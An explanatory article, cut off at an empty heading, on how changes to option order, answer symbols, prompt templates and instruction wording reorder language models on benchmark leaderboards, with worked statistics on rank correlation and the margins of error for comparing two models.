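# How small changes to a benchmark reorder language models on leaderboards

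## How benchmark scores become a ranking and how two rankings are compared

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known correct answers. Developers and researchers use leaderboards to choose among models. One of the largest was the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for it from 2023 on and has since archived the project.

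A model's place in such a table depends partly on choices unrelated to what the model knows, such as the order of the answer options, the letters that label them, the wording of the instructions and the rule for scoring its output as right or wrong. A perturbation is a small change to one of these choices that is meant to leave the question and its correct answer the same. Comparing the rankings before and after a perturbation shows whether the same models still lead. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order switches after the perturbation.

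Researchers have given four answers to whether and why small benchmark changes reorder models. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, hold that rankings are fragile, so anyone who takes a published order at face value risks a serious mistake. Others find that scores move while the order mostly holds, because a perturbation tends to lower all models' scores by similar amounts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute most of the instability to rigid scoring rules that mark correct answers wrong when they appear in an unexpected form. A more statistical explanation is that the models that change places were too close together for the test to separate them. All four answers can be partly true because they concern different things: how far scores move, how unevenly they move across models, which scoring rule is used, and how large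 the gap between models was before the change.

### Two tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of two multiple-choice tests that recur in this literature. The test covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and draws on practice exams and similar material. Every question has four options, so blind guessing yields about 25%. The original paper gives 14,079 test questions, but later studies use a version with 14,042. By 2024 nearly every new model came with an MMLU score. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that runs its own leaderboards, complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers obtained those scores with non-standard prompts, which made them hard to compare.

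The other test is ARC-Challenge. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, started from 7,787 school science questions and kept the 2,590 that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched web text for a sentence matching the question and an option; the other measured how often words from the question and the option occur together. The test portion has 1,172 questions, nearly all with four options and the rest with three or five. These questions are no longer hard for several openly available models, which Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, found to score above 90% when the options were visible.

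### From one question to a score

One ARC-Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and luster is correct. The word-association program failed on it because "mineral" and "hardness" often occur together.

A language model splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes two ways to get an answer from the model. An evaluator can read the probabilities it assigns to particular continuations, or have it generate text token by token and inspect that text.

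Symbol scoring belongs to the first kind. The prompt contains the question, the four options labeled with the symbols A to D, and the word "Answer:" at the end. Evaluators usually put a few solved questions first (five, for MMLU) so that the model continues the pattern. A program looks up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable of the four as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way. Suppose the model gives A 30%, D 15%, and B and C 5% each. It earns the point for luster even if the most likely next token is an irrelevant word at 40%, because the program compares only the four letters.

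In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:", without the options. The program appends "luster", "mass", "weight" and "hardness" in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to each. If an option has several tokens, the program adds up the logarithms of their probabilities. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, lists the usual corrections: dividing the sum by the number of tokens or characters, or subtracting the log-probability of the same option after a bare "Answer:", so that only the support coming from the question counts. Because models differ in how they split text into tokens, the software described in EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* divides by the length in bytes instead.

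The correction can determine which answer is selected. In the following invented example, the model's log-probabilities for the four texts without the question are −11.0, −7.0, −7.5 and −9.5.

| Option text | Log-probability after the question | Divided by characters | Minus log-probability without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| luster (correct) | −6.0 | −1.00 | +5.0 |
| mass | −4.2 | −1.05 | +2.8 |
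| weight | −4.5 | −0.75 | +3.0 |
| hardness | −5.0 | −0.63 | +4.5 |

In each column, the option with the highest number is selected as the answer. The uncorrected sum selects mass, the per-character score selects hardness, and the subtraction selects luster, even though all three use the same model outputs. The best correction also varies by model. When Gu and colleagues ran 15 models on ARC-Challenge, the subtraction gave the highest accuracy for ten of them, and dividing by the number of characters did so for the other five.

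A deeper limitation of cloze scoring is that the model doesn't see the alternatives, which some questions depend on. Borchmann gives the example of a question about which of several items has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse. He had GPT-4o classify the questions in ARC-Challenge, and it classified 31% as hardly answerable in this form. When he put the options in the prompt, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64% to 93%. Evaluators still use cloze scoring, mainly for small models and models early in training, which often cannot yet handle lettered options.

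Hybrid scoring puts the options in the prompt but scores their texts, not their letters. The model's probability for "luster" is compared with its probability for "hardness", after adjusting for length. The prompts differ slightly between papers. Alzahrani and colleagues label the options with letters, while Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, list them without labels.

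When a model writes out its answer, a separate step must check whether the text is correct. Commercial models can often be scored only this way, because their providers do not always expose token probabilities. Suppose the model writes that one can see how a mineral shines, so the property is its luster. A strict extraction rule that looks for a final letter would find none and record an error, while a looser rule might match the word "luster". *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both strict and flexible extraction to ARC-Challenge answers in which the model reasons before answering. The alternative to extraction rules is an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

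Whichever method the evaluator picks, each answer is marked 1 or 0. A model's score is the average across questions, and the leaderboard ranks models by that score.

### What a perturbation changes

An evaluator can change any stage of this procedure. One change is to the order of the options, so that luster is third instead of first. Another is to the answer symbols. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A to D with common characters such as "$" and "&", and in another run with rare ones such as a Cyrillic letter. The evaluator can also change the prompt template, which is the fixed text and layout around each question. Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU and found that two put "Question:" before the question, one put "Choices:" before the options, and one left out the line naming the subject. The instructions can also be paraphrased, and Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write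 12 versions for their multiple-choice tests. Finally, the evaluator can change only the scoring method.

Under cloze scoring, the options never appear together in the prompt, so their order and labels cannot affect the score. Reordering can make some MMLU questions invalid, because options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" stop making sense when they move. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore checked and edited three subjects by hand before shuffling their options.

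### Comparing two rankings

Take a panel (the set of models that a study ranks) of five invented models, V to Z, before and after a perturbation.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Change | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 72 | 69 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 68 | 66 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 65 | 55 | −10 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 63 | 61 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 58 | 57 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models form ten pairs. Eight keep their order and two (X with Y and X with Z) reverse, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. The share of pairs that reversed is (1 − tau)/2, which is 20% here.

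Spearman's rho works on ranks. For K models it is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (K × (K² − 1)).

The rank changes here are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Squaring makes large moves count for more than small ones. If V had swapped places with W, and X with Y, there would again be two reversed pairs and a tau of 0.6, but the squares would add up to 4 and rho would be 0.8.

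Alzahrani and colleagues write that they report (tau + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, but their figures do not fit that description. For an experiment that moved every correct answer to position D, the accuracies they list for 11 models imply that 4 of the 55 pairs reversed. That gives a plain tau of 0.855, which is the number they print; the rescaled value would be 0.927. On the plain scale, a value near 0.5 means that about a quarter of the pairs reversed. Tau can also be negative. Qian and colleagues found a tau of −0.6 between two complete evaluation setups for six models, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs reversed.

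One swap between neighbours lowers rho more when fewer models are ranked, to 0.8 with four models but only to 0.99 with 11. Studies also differ in which rankings they compare. Alzahrani and colleagues compare each perturbed ranking with the original, while Hua and colleagues average rho over all 66 pairs of rankings from their 12 templates.

Neither coefficient accounts for the score gap, the difference between two models' scores on the same test. In the unperturbed MMLU results of Alzahrani and colleagues, Yi-6b scored 61.12% and Llama2-70b-chat scored 61.11%, a difference of one or two questions in 14,042. Reversing that pair lowers tau by as much as reversing two models 20 points apart.

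### When a pair changes places

Let model X lead model Y by a gap of g points. A perturbation changes X's score by a and Y's by b, with losses as negative numbers. The new gap is g + a − b, and the order flips when this falls below zero, that is, when

b − a > g.

X falls below Y only if its loss exceeds Y's by more than its original lead. In the table, X led Y by 2 points and lost 8 more points than Y, so their order reversed. V led W by 4 points and lost 1 more point than W, so their order stayed the same.

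Any part of the shift that the two models share cancels out of b − a. A perturbation that lowered every model's score by 20 points would be alarming, but it would leave the ranking unchanged. In practice, very large losses are seldom equal, because weak models that start near the guessing rate cannot lose 20 points. Shared gains also cancel. When Borchmann switched from hidden to visible options on ARC-Challenge, Llama 65B rose from 55.6% to 70.2% and Mistral 7B rose from 54.1% to 74.6%. The pair reversed because Mistral 7B gained 5.9 points more than Llama 65B, which had led by only 1.5.

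For a given gap between two models' scores, how often a perturbation reverses their order depends on the correlation between their score shifts. Suppose that across many perturbations each model's shift follows a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of s, and that the two shifts correlate at r. The difference between the shifts then has a standard deviation of s × √(2(1 − r)). With s = 3 points and r = 0.9, this is 1.34 points, so a gap of 2 points is about 1.5 standard deviations from zero and the pair reverses about 7% of the time. If the shifts are independent, the standard deviation is 4.24 points and the same pair reverses about 32% of the time, even though each model's score varies no more than before. A gap of 5 points reverses in roughly 1 in 10,000 perturbations when r = 0.9 and in 12% of them when the shifts are independent.

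The assumption of equal averages favors the leader, because a model that has adapted to one test format may lose more than its rivals when the format changes. If the leader loses m points more on average, the effective gap is g − m. When m equals g, the chance of a reversal is one half, regardless of the correlation.

The size of score changes, which many reports of sensitivity emphasise, is on its own weak evidence about rankings. A perturbation reverses the order of two models only if it changes their scores by different amounts and that difference exceeds the original gap between them.

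### How large a gap a test can measure

The gap g is an estimate, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and another selection would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and derives the uncertainty of a comparison from that assumption.

Both models answer the same n questions, so the calculation can work question by question. Record +1 where only X is right, −1 where only Y is right, and 0 where both are right or both wrong. The average of these numbers is the gap d, as a fraction. The average of their squares is q, the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, q − d², and the standard error of the gap is

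√((q − d²)/n).

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions (q = 0.2), and the gap d is small enough that d² is negligible. The margin is then 5 points either way on 300 questions, about the size of the three subjects that Alzahrani and colleagues edited. It is 2.6 points on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge and 0.7 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU.

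This paired calculation gives a smaller margin of error than one that treats the two scores as unrelated. For two models near 70% on ARC-Challenge, the unpaired margin would be 3.7 points, which is larger because the formula leaves out the models' tendency to fail on the same hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired version for general use, since it takes no extra resources to run. It requires the answers to individual questions, so a reader who has only the two leaderboard scores cannot compute it.

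The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Several questions about the same passage provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that the correct standard error for a single score on one reading test was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2026 result by Messing, who estimated that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Statisticians can use standard errors to calculate a rank set, the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty of the scores.

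Adding questions shrinks this margin but does not reduce the shifts that a perturbation causes. A 2-point lead on 300 questions is within the margin even with the prompt unchanged. The same lead on all of MMLU is well outside it, but a format change that lowers the leader's score by 3 points more than its rival's will still reverse their order. For several of their larger tests, Gu and colleagues use a sample of only 1,000 questions, on the grounds that variation from prompt formatting and similar choices would generally outweigh any precision the remaining questions added.

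## Evidence that option order and answer symbols reorder models

The strongest evidence that rankings are fragile comes from Alzahrani and colleagues, who tested 11 openly available models on more than 22 versions of MMLU. They were six Llama2 models, two Yi models, two Mistral models and phi-2, all from 2023. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and "chat" or "Instruct" means it was further trained to follow instructions.

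### What reordered the models and what did not

One experiment shuffled the option texts and left the letters A to D in place. Yi-6b fell from 3rd place to 9th as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%. Llama2-13b-chat gained 6 points and rose to 5th. Yi-34b and Llama2-70b stayed 1st and 2nd. The published table has Llama2-13b-chat starting 9th, but the accuracies in the appendix put it 10th. The caption also gives Yi-6b's fall as five places, although the ranks next to it show six.

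The coefficient for this experiment, again plain tau, is 0.564. The accuracies imply that 12 of the 55 model pairs reversed, with the tie at 37.6% split according to the printed ranks, and (43 − 12)/55 is 0.564. Ten of the 12 reversals involve Yi-6b or Llama2-13b-chat.

The counts below come from the accuracies that Alzahrani and colleagues published. The prompts contained no solved examples (zero-shot), except in the last row.

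| Change to MMLU | Questions | Reversed pairs (of 55) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shuffled | 300 | 12 | 0.564 |
| A to D replaced by common characters | 14,042 | 11 | 0.600 |
| A to D replaced by rare characters | 14,042 | 10 | 0.636 |
| Correct answer always at A | 14,042 | 15 | 0.455 |
| Correct answer always at B | 14,042 | 13 | 0.527 |
| Correct answer always at C | 14,042 | 13 | 0.527 |
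| Correct answer always at D | 14,042 | 4 | 0.855 |
| "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" | 14,042 | 2 | 0.927 |
| Subject name removed | 14,042 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Five solved examples from other subjects | 14,042 | 1 or 2 | 0.964 or 0.927 |

The paper's main text gives 0.689 and 0.733 for the two sets of replacement symbols. Those values fit a panel of ten models without phi-2, while the appendix values in the table cover all 11. Leaving out phi-2 makes a difference because the model lost more than 22 points with either set and fell from 6th to 10th.

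Yi-6b also did badly with new answer symbols. It lost 14.3 points with the common characters, while Llama2-13b-chat lost only 5.0, so Yi-6b went from leading by 8 points to trailing by 1.2. The choice of replacement symbols mattered too, as Mistral-7b lost 16.9 points with the common characters and 6.9 with the rare ones.

The small changes in the last three rows left the order almost intact. When the solved examples came from other subjects, every model lost between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so only models with close scores could switch places. Alzahrani and colleagues also tried trivially easy examples, which moved every score by less than 3 points from its zero-shot value and reversed two or three pairs.

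One of their results is smaller than it looks. As *ABCD* (2026) notes, solved examples can introduce a bias of their own, because a model may pick up on which letters are correct in them. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore gave every solved example the same correct letter, and they report losses of 11 to 28 points. However, they compared the new scores on three difficult subjects with scores on all of MMLU. Compared with the five-example scores for the same three subjects, given in the appendix, most changes are under 3 points, and several are gains.

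### Selection bias

The same reordering affects models differently because they differ in selection bias, the tendency to favor certain option positions or answer symbols regardless of the question. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined this bias in 20 models. In a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions where each letter was correct 250 times, Llama-30B chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for 15.8%. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often, for 32.3%.

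Zheng and colleagues measure the bias through a model's recall for each letter, which is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model gets right. An unbiased model has nearly equal recalls, so their standard deviation indicates how strong the bias is. The preferred letters differed even between models from the same family trained on the same data, which makes it hard to predict which model a given order will help. Each model's preferences were moderately similar across subject areas.

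The fixed-position tests show these differences. The table gives accuracies from Alzahrani and colleagues for four of the models they tested, with the average of the four fixed positions added.

| Model | Original MMLU | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Average of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 53.1 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 71.8 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
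| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 | 44.6 |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |

With every correct answer at A, Llama2-7b rose ten places, from last to first. With every correct answer at B, Llama2-7b-chat rose from 10th to 2nd. The paper's abstract gives changes of "up to 8 positions", which matches the second result but understates the first. Zheng and colleagues found similar jumps among six models. On the original test, llama-30B trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 53.1% to 67.2%, but with the answers at A it led by 68.2% to 65.3%. With the answers at D, an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B went from last to first, and 8 of the 15 pairs of models switched order.

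A simple calculation shows how selection bias produces such results. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly in any order and guesses on the rest, choosing position j with probability b(j). If every correct answer is at position j, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × b(j).

The four guessing probabilities add up to 1, so the four accuracies add up to 1 + 3k, which gives k. For Llama2-7b, k is 0.19 and the probability of guessing A is 0.59. For Yi-34b, k is 0.64 and the probability of guessing A is 0.05. When all the correct answers are at A, Llama2-7b, the weaker model, gains enough from guessing to score 0.2 points higher than Yi-34b.

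Leaderboards don't put every correct answer in the same position, so these tests show how the models respond to position but don't predict how a published ranking will behave. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, the average accuracy in this calculation is k + (1 − k)/4, which does not depend on the guessing probabilities. MMLU's answer key is close to even, with A correct for 3,222 questions, B for 3,462, C for 3,582 and D for 3,776. Ranking the 11 models by the average of their four fixed-position scores reverses only one pair of the original ranking, Llama2-70b-chat and Mistral-7b, which were 1.5 points apart. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that, on a test for teachers with a roughly balanced key, a single ordinary run scored very close to the average of the four fixed positions.

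Correct answers are much less evenly spread across the options within some MMLU subjects. In high school statistics, D is correct for 102 of 216 questions. If the models' biases toward particular options are as strong there as on the whole test, that imbalance lowers Llama2-7b-chat's score by 4.7 points and raises Mistral-7b-Instruct's by 1.3, compared with a key in which each option is correct equally often. The gap between two models on a single subject can therefore shift by 6 points for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of that subject.

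Selection bias has persisted since 2023. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models answer MMLU questions directly and without examples, and found differences of 1.6 to 15.3 points between the best and worst positions.

### Letters or positions

In a normal prompt, the first option is also option A. A model's preference for it may come from the letter, which researchers call token bias, or from its place in the list, which they call position bias. Reordering the option texts changes each text's letter and position together, and *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) predicts that the two effects add up when they favor the same option.

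Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate bias toward particular letters from bias toward particular positions. In the first, they scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C and a letter no longer indicated a position. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of the recalls was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of selection bias and that position bias was irregular. Without the letters, position bias was marginal in gpt-3.5-turbo but still pronounced in llama-30B and Falcon-40B. Removing the letters slightly increased the overall bias of two Llama2 models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, possibly because the two biases had offset each other.

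Removing the letters in the second experiment also forced Zheng and colleagues to score the open models by the length-adjusted probability of each option's text, so part of the reduction may come from the new scoring rule. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the first experiment on all of MMLU by moving each option together with its letter. The standard deviation of the recalls fell by 9.0 points for Llama2-70b-chat and rose by 15.2 points for Llama2-7b. Alzahrani and colleagues considered these results too inconsistent to rule out position bias.

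More recent work found a larger role for position. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, tested two small open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, on five sets of classification and decision questions. Moving only the letters changed 9.1% of Gemma's answers and 14.0% of Qwen's. Moving the options with their letters changed 12.0% and 22.7%, at least as many as a full shuffle did. A position effect also appears when models write multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), removing the labels made the models more likely to put the correct answer first.

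The results of Zheng and colleagues and of Teng and colleagues can be reconciled more easily because the two teams measured different things. Unequal recalls show a consistent preference across many questions. The share of changed answers also includes effects that favor the first option in one question and the last in another, which can change many answers without making the recalls unequal. Letters could therefore account for most of the consistent preference while positions account for more of the changed answers.

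Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, because position then tips the choice. Position effects would therefore depend on the question. One of their examples asks what most items in shops are, even during a sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive".

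Researchers tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, two earlier OpenAI models, on five sets of questions. For each question, they looked for one order of the answer options that made the model right and another that made it wrong. On a set of abstract algebra questions from MMLU, GPT-4 scored 57% with the original order, 80% with the most helpful orders and 27% with the most harmful ones. The last two scores are extremes because the researchers used the correct answers to pick a separate order for every question and model. A leaderboard gives all models the same order, so an overlap between two models' ranges does not show that an ordinary shuffle would reverse their ranking.

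Several of their observations support the conjecture. The models were more sensitive to order on tests where they made more errors. On more than 60% of the questions where order affected GPT-4's answers, it also affected InstructGPT's. When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer to these questions, they answered yes in over 94% of cases. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) later measured uncertainty more directly by having Qwen3-8B judge each option alone, where order cannot matter. On questions with 20 options, shuffling the options changed 7% of the answers when the model's probability for its top option was close to 1, and more than a third when it was below 0.8.

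The same option order can help one model and hurt another, even on questions that both find difficult. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the arrangement that most helped GPT-4 pick its preferred option over the runner-up put the preferred option near the start and the runner-up near the end. For InstructGPT, the best arrangement was the reverse. Such differences can change the ranking. If all models were unsure about the same questions and reacted in the same way, much of the effect on their scores would be shared and the ranking would hold.

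### How far an ordinary shuffle reorders models

The main objection to Alzahrani and colleagues' shuffling result is that the test was small. They used only the three subjects they had edited by hand (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts), each with 100 questions. Nine of the 11 models scored between 31.7% and 42.0%, so models next to each other in the ranking were typically about 1.3 points, or four questions, apart.

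At such low accuracies many answers are guesses, and shuffling the options produces new guesses. Suppose a shuffle changes whether a model is right on 30% of the questions, with gains as likely as losses. Its score then shifts by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.3/300), or 3.2 points, and the gap between two models shifts by 4.5 points if their changes are independent. Many neighboring models would swap ranks even if none had a systematic bias. Yi-6b's loss of 8.3 points is 2.6 standard deviations, which is unusual for one model, but the chance that at least one of 11 models moves that far is roughly one in ten. The 30% is an assumption, and a lower figure would make Yi-6b's fall harder to explain by luck. Even so, one shuffle of 300 questions is not enough to tell whether a different shuffle would also lower Yi-6b's score.

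The effect seems smaller across the whole test. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved each option together with its letter on all of MMLU, every model lost between 1.3 and 9.7 points of accuracy. Only 3 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, for a tau of 0.891, and the models in those pairs had been at most 1.4 points apart. The shuffle of the three subjects left the letters in place, so this result does not replace repeating that experiment on all of MMLU.

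Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, made two versions of the full MMLU benchmark by shuffling the option texts while keeping the letters in place. They tested ten models with five solved examples. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and the shuffled version, then averaged the scores over the two shuffled versions. Some models lost much more than others. Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 6.2% of its original score, falling from 80.3 to 75.3, while Falcon-40B-Instruct lost 27.2%, falling from 54.7 to 39.8.

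This score cannot exceed the original accuracy, because a question answered wrong in the original order never counts. It also falls more for weaker models, which have more lucky guesses to lose. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly in any order and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Its expected score in both orders is k + (1 − k)/16, since it must guess right twice. In percentage points, the expected score in both orders is 25 less than 1.25 times the expected accuracy.

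| Model | Original MMLU | Right in both orders | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 |

For two of these models, guessing accounts for the whole loss. Across all ten, the observed score is at most 3.6 points below the score expected if guessing caused the whole loss. These remaining differences may reflect real sensitivity to order, but they are much smaller than a reader would infer from the published percentages. Guessing alone would leave the ranking unchanged, since a model with a higher original score has a higher expected score in both orders. In the published results, the two Mixtral models, which were 0.2 points apart, are the only pair of the 45 to switch places.

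Shuffling moves the correct answer, but it could also make some questions slightly harder, which may explain some of the remaining loss. Gupta and colleagues report that over 95% of MMLU originally presented its options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Designers of tests for people recommend such an order because a random one can make questions needlessly difficult for weaker students.

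*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark for models that process both text and images, reports an even smaller effect. Shuffling the options changed accuracy by 0.33% and did not change the ranking.

The replacement symbols are better evidence for fragility than the shuffle, because Alzahrani and colleagues tested them on all 14,042 questions. With that many questions, sampling error for the gap between two models is around one point, much smaller than Yi-6b's 8-point lead over Llama2-13b-chat, which disappeared with both sets of symbols. One objection is that no published test labels its options with "$" or a Cyrillic letter, and that a model's trouble with odd labels reveals little about its knowledge. Phi-2's results support this objection. With the rare symbols, the standard deviation of its recalls rose from 4 to 39 points, close to the 43 of a model that gives the same symbol every time.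 It had largely stopped responding to the questions, although it answered more than half of them correctly when the labels were letters.

But if phi-2 fails with new labels because of their format, some of its success with the usual labels also comes from format. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that training may have overfitted models such as Yi-6b to the benchmark's layout, but they could not check this because the training data are not public. For an application that never presents lettered options, it is unclear why the models' ranking under A to D should count for more than their ranking under another set of symbols.

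## Evidence that prompt templates and wording reorder models

Changes to the prompt template are harder to dismiss than unusual answer symbols, which no published test uses. A leaderboard's developers have to choose between formats such as "Answer:" and "ANSWER -", and neither is more correct. If such choices reorder models, a published ranking depends partly on an arbitrary decision by its developers.

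### Separators, spacing and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent prompt templates. Each template is a series of fields, such as the word "Passage" followed by a colon and the text of a passage. The templates can differ in the separator after the field name, the spacing between fields, the capitalization of the name and the style of numbering, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals, but not in their wording. They drew ten templates for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tested Llama-2 and Falcon models on 1,000 questions per task, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The median difference between a model's best and worst template was 7.5 points.

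They also measured how often a model that trailed another by at least 2 points under one template led it by at least 2 points under a different one. This happened 14.1% of the time for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, although one has five times as many parameters as the other, and 14.0% of the time for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Each of these reversals required the gap to swing by at least 4 points, whereas an ordinary rank reversal only requires it to change sign.

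In 76% of the reversals in the first pair, both leads were statistically significant, in opposite directions, so sampling error does not explain most of them. For the second pair the share was 47%. Multiplying these shares by the reversal rates gives about 11% for the first pair and 7% for the second, which is how often an evaluator who had found a lead of 2 points or more could have obtained a significant result for the other model by changing the template.

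Sclar and colleagues found that a template's effect on one model only weakly predicts its effect on another. The correlation between score shifts, r in the earlier formula, is therefore low. Little of the shift cancels when an evaluator compares two models, so changing the template can reorder them.

Changing one element at a time, such as one separator, moved accuracy by 5 points or more in only 11% of cases, but some of the changes were much larger. On a task that asks for the type of stereotype in a short passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The researchers picked that example for its size, but they found no way to predict which edits would matter. When they made two edits in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three accuracies (before, between and after the edits)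 were in random order.

### Paraphrased instructions

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) changed the wording of the instruction, which the grammar leaves fixed, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 5,000 paraphrases. The main evaluation covered 16 open models with between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, and a smaller one covered four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases for 25 of the tasks. An annotator then removed the faulty ones, about 10% for LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language tasks, and 16% for BIG-bench Hard, a collection of tasks that models found difficult. The other 14 tasks came from BIG-bench Lite, and for each of them the researchers used 7 to 12 instructions that people had written.

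Each instruction produces a ranking of the models, and Kendall's W measures how well all these rankings agree. For m instructions and n models, add up each model's ranks over all instructions to get its rank sum R, and let R̄ be the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × (sum of (R − R̄)² over the models) / (m² × (n³ − n)).

W is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking, because the rank sums then lie as far apart as possible, and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common, because the sums are then nearly equal. The average Spearman's rho over all pairs of instructions is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of instructions. This experiment has 175 to 240 paraphrases per task, so the average rho nearly equals W.

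On the ten LMENTRY tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so two randomly chosen paraphrases of the same instruction gave rankings with a rho of only about 0.5 on the typical task. This was despite the largest model having nearly 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Agreement was higher on BIG-bench Hard, with W between 0.63 and 0.87. For those tasks, the researchers used only the 11 largest models and added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt, which may have helped. Human-written instructions gave values from 0.32 to 0.91, so the disagreement is not limited to paraphrases written by a language model.

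Changing one word in a prompt can reverse the order of two models by a wide margin. One LMENTRY task asks for a word without a given letter. With the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter", Flan-T5-large scored 54% and the larger Flan-T5-XL scored 19%. When the researchers replaced "excludes" with "lacks", Flan-T5-large fell to 12% and Flan-T5-XL rose to 81%. The test appears to have only 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet, since all the accuracies reported for this task fit that number. Even so, Flan-T5-large lost 11 correct answers and Flan-T5-XL gained 16, too many to explain by a few lucky guesses.

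The best-known reversals in the paper by Mizrahi and colleagues call for more caution. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranks first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. They chose that pair from the roughly 15,000 that 175 paraphrases can form because it had the lowest rank correlation (tau) on the task. They also report that 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases have at least one pair with a negative tau, which is again the worst case among thousands. They tested each instruction on only 100 questions, so a few changed answers could swap models with similar scores.

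They also ran a Friedman test, which compares repeated measurements on the same subjects, and found significant differences in performance between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks. This is weaker evidence about rankings than W, because an instruction that lowered every model's score equally would also produce such a difference without changing the order. W depends only on the order of the models and averages over all the paraphrases.

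### Typos, padding and other noise

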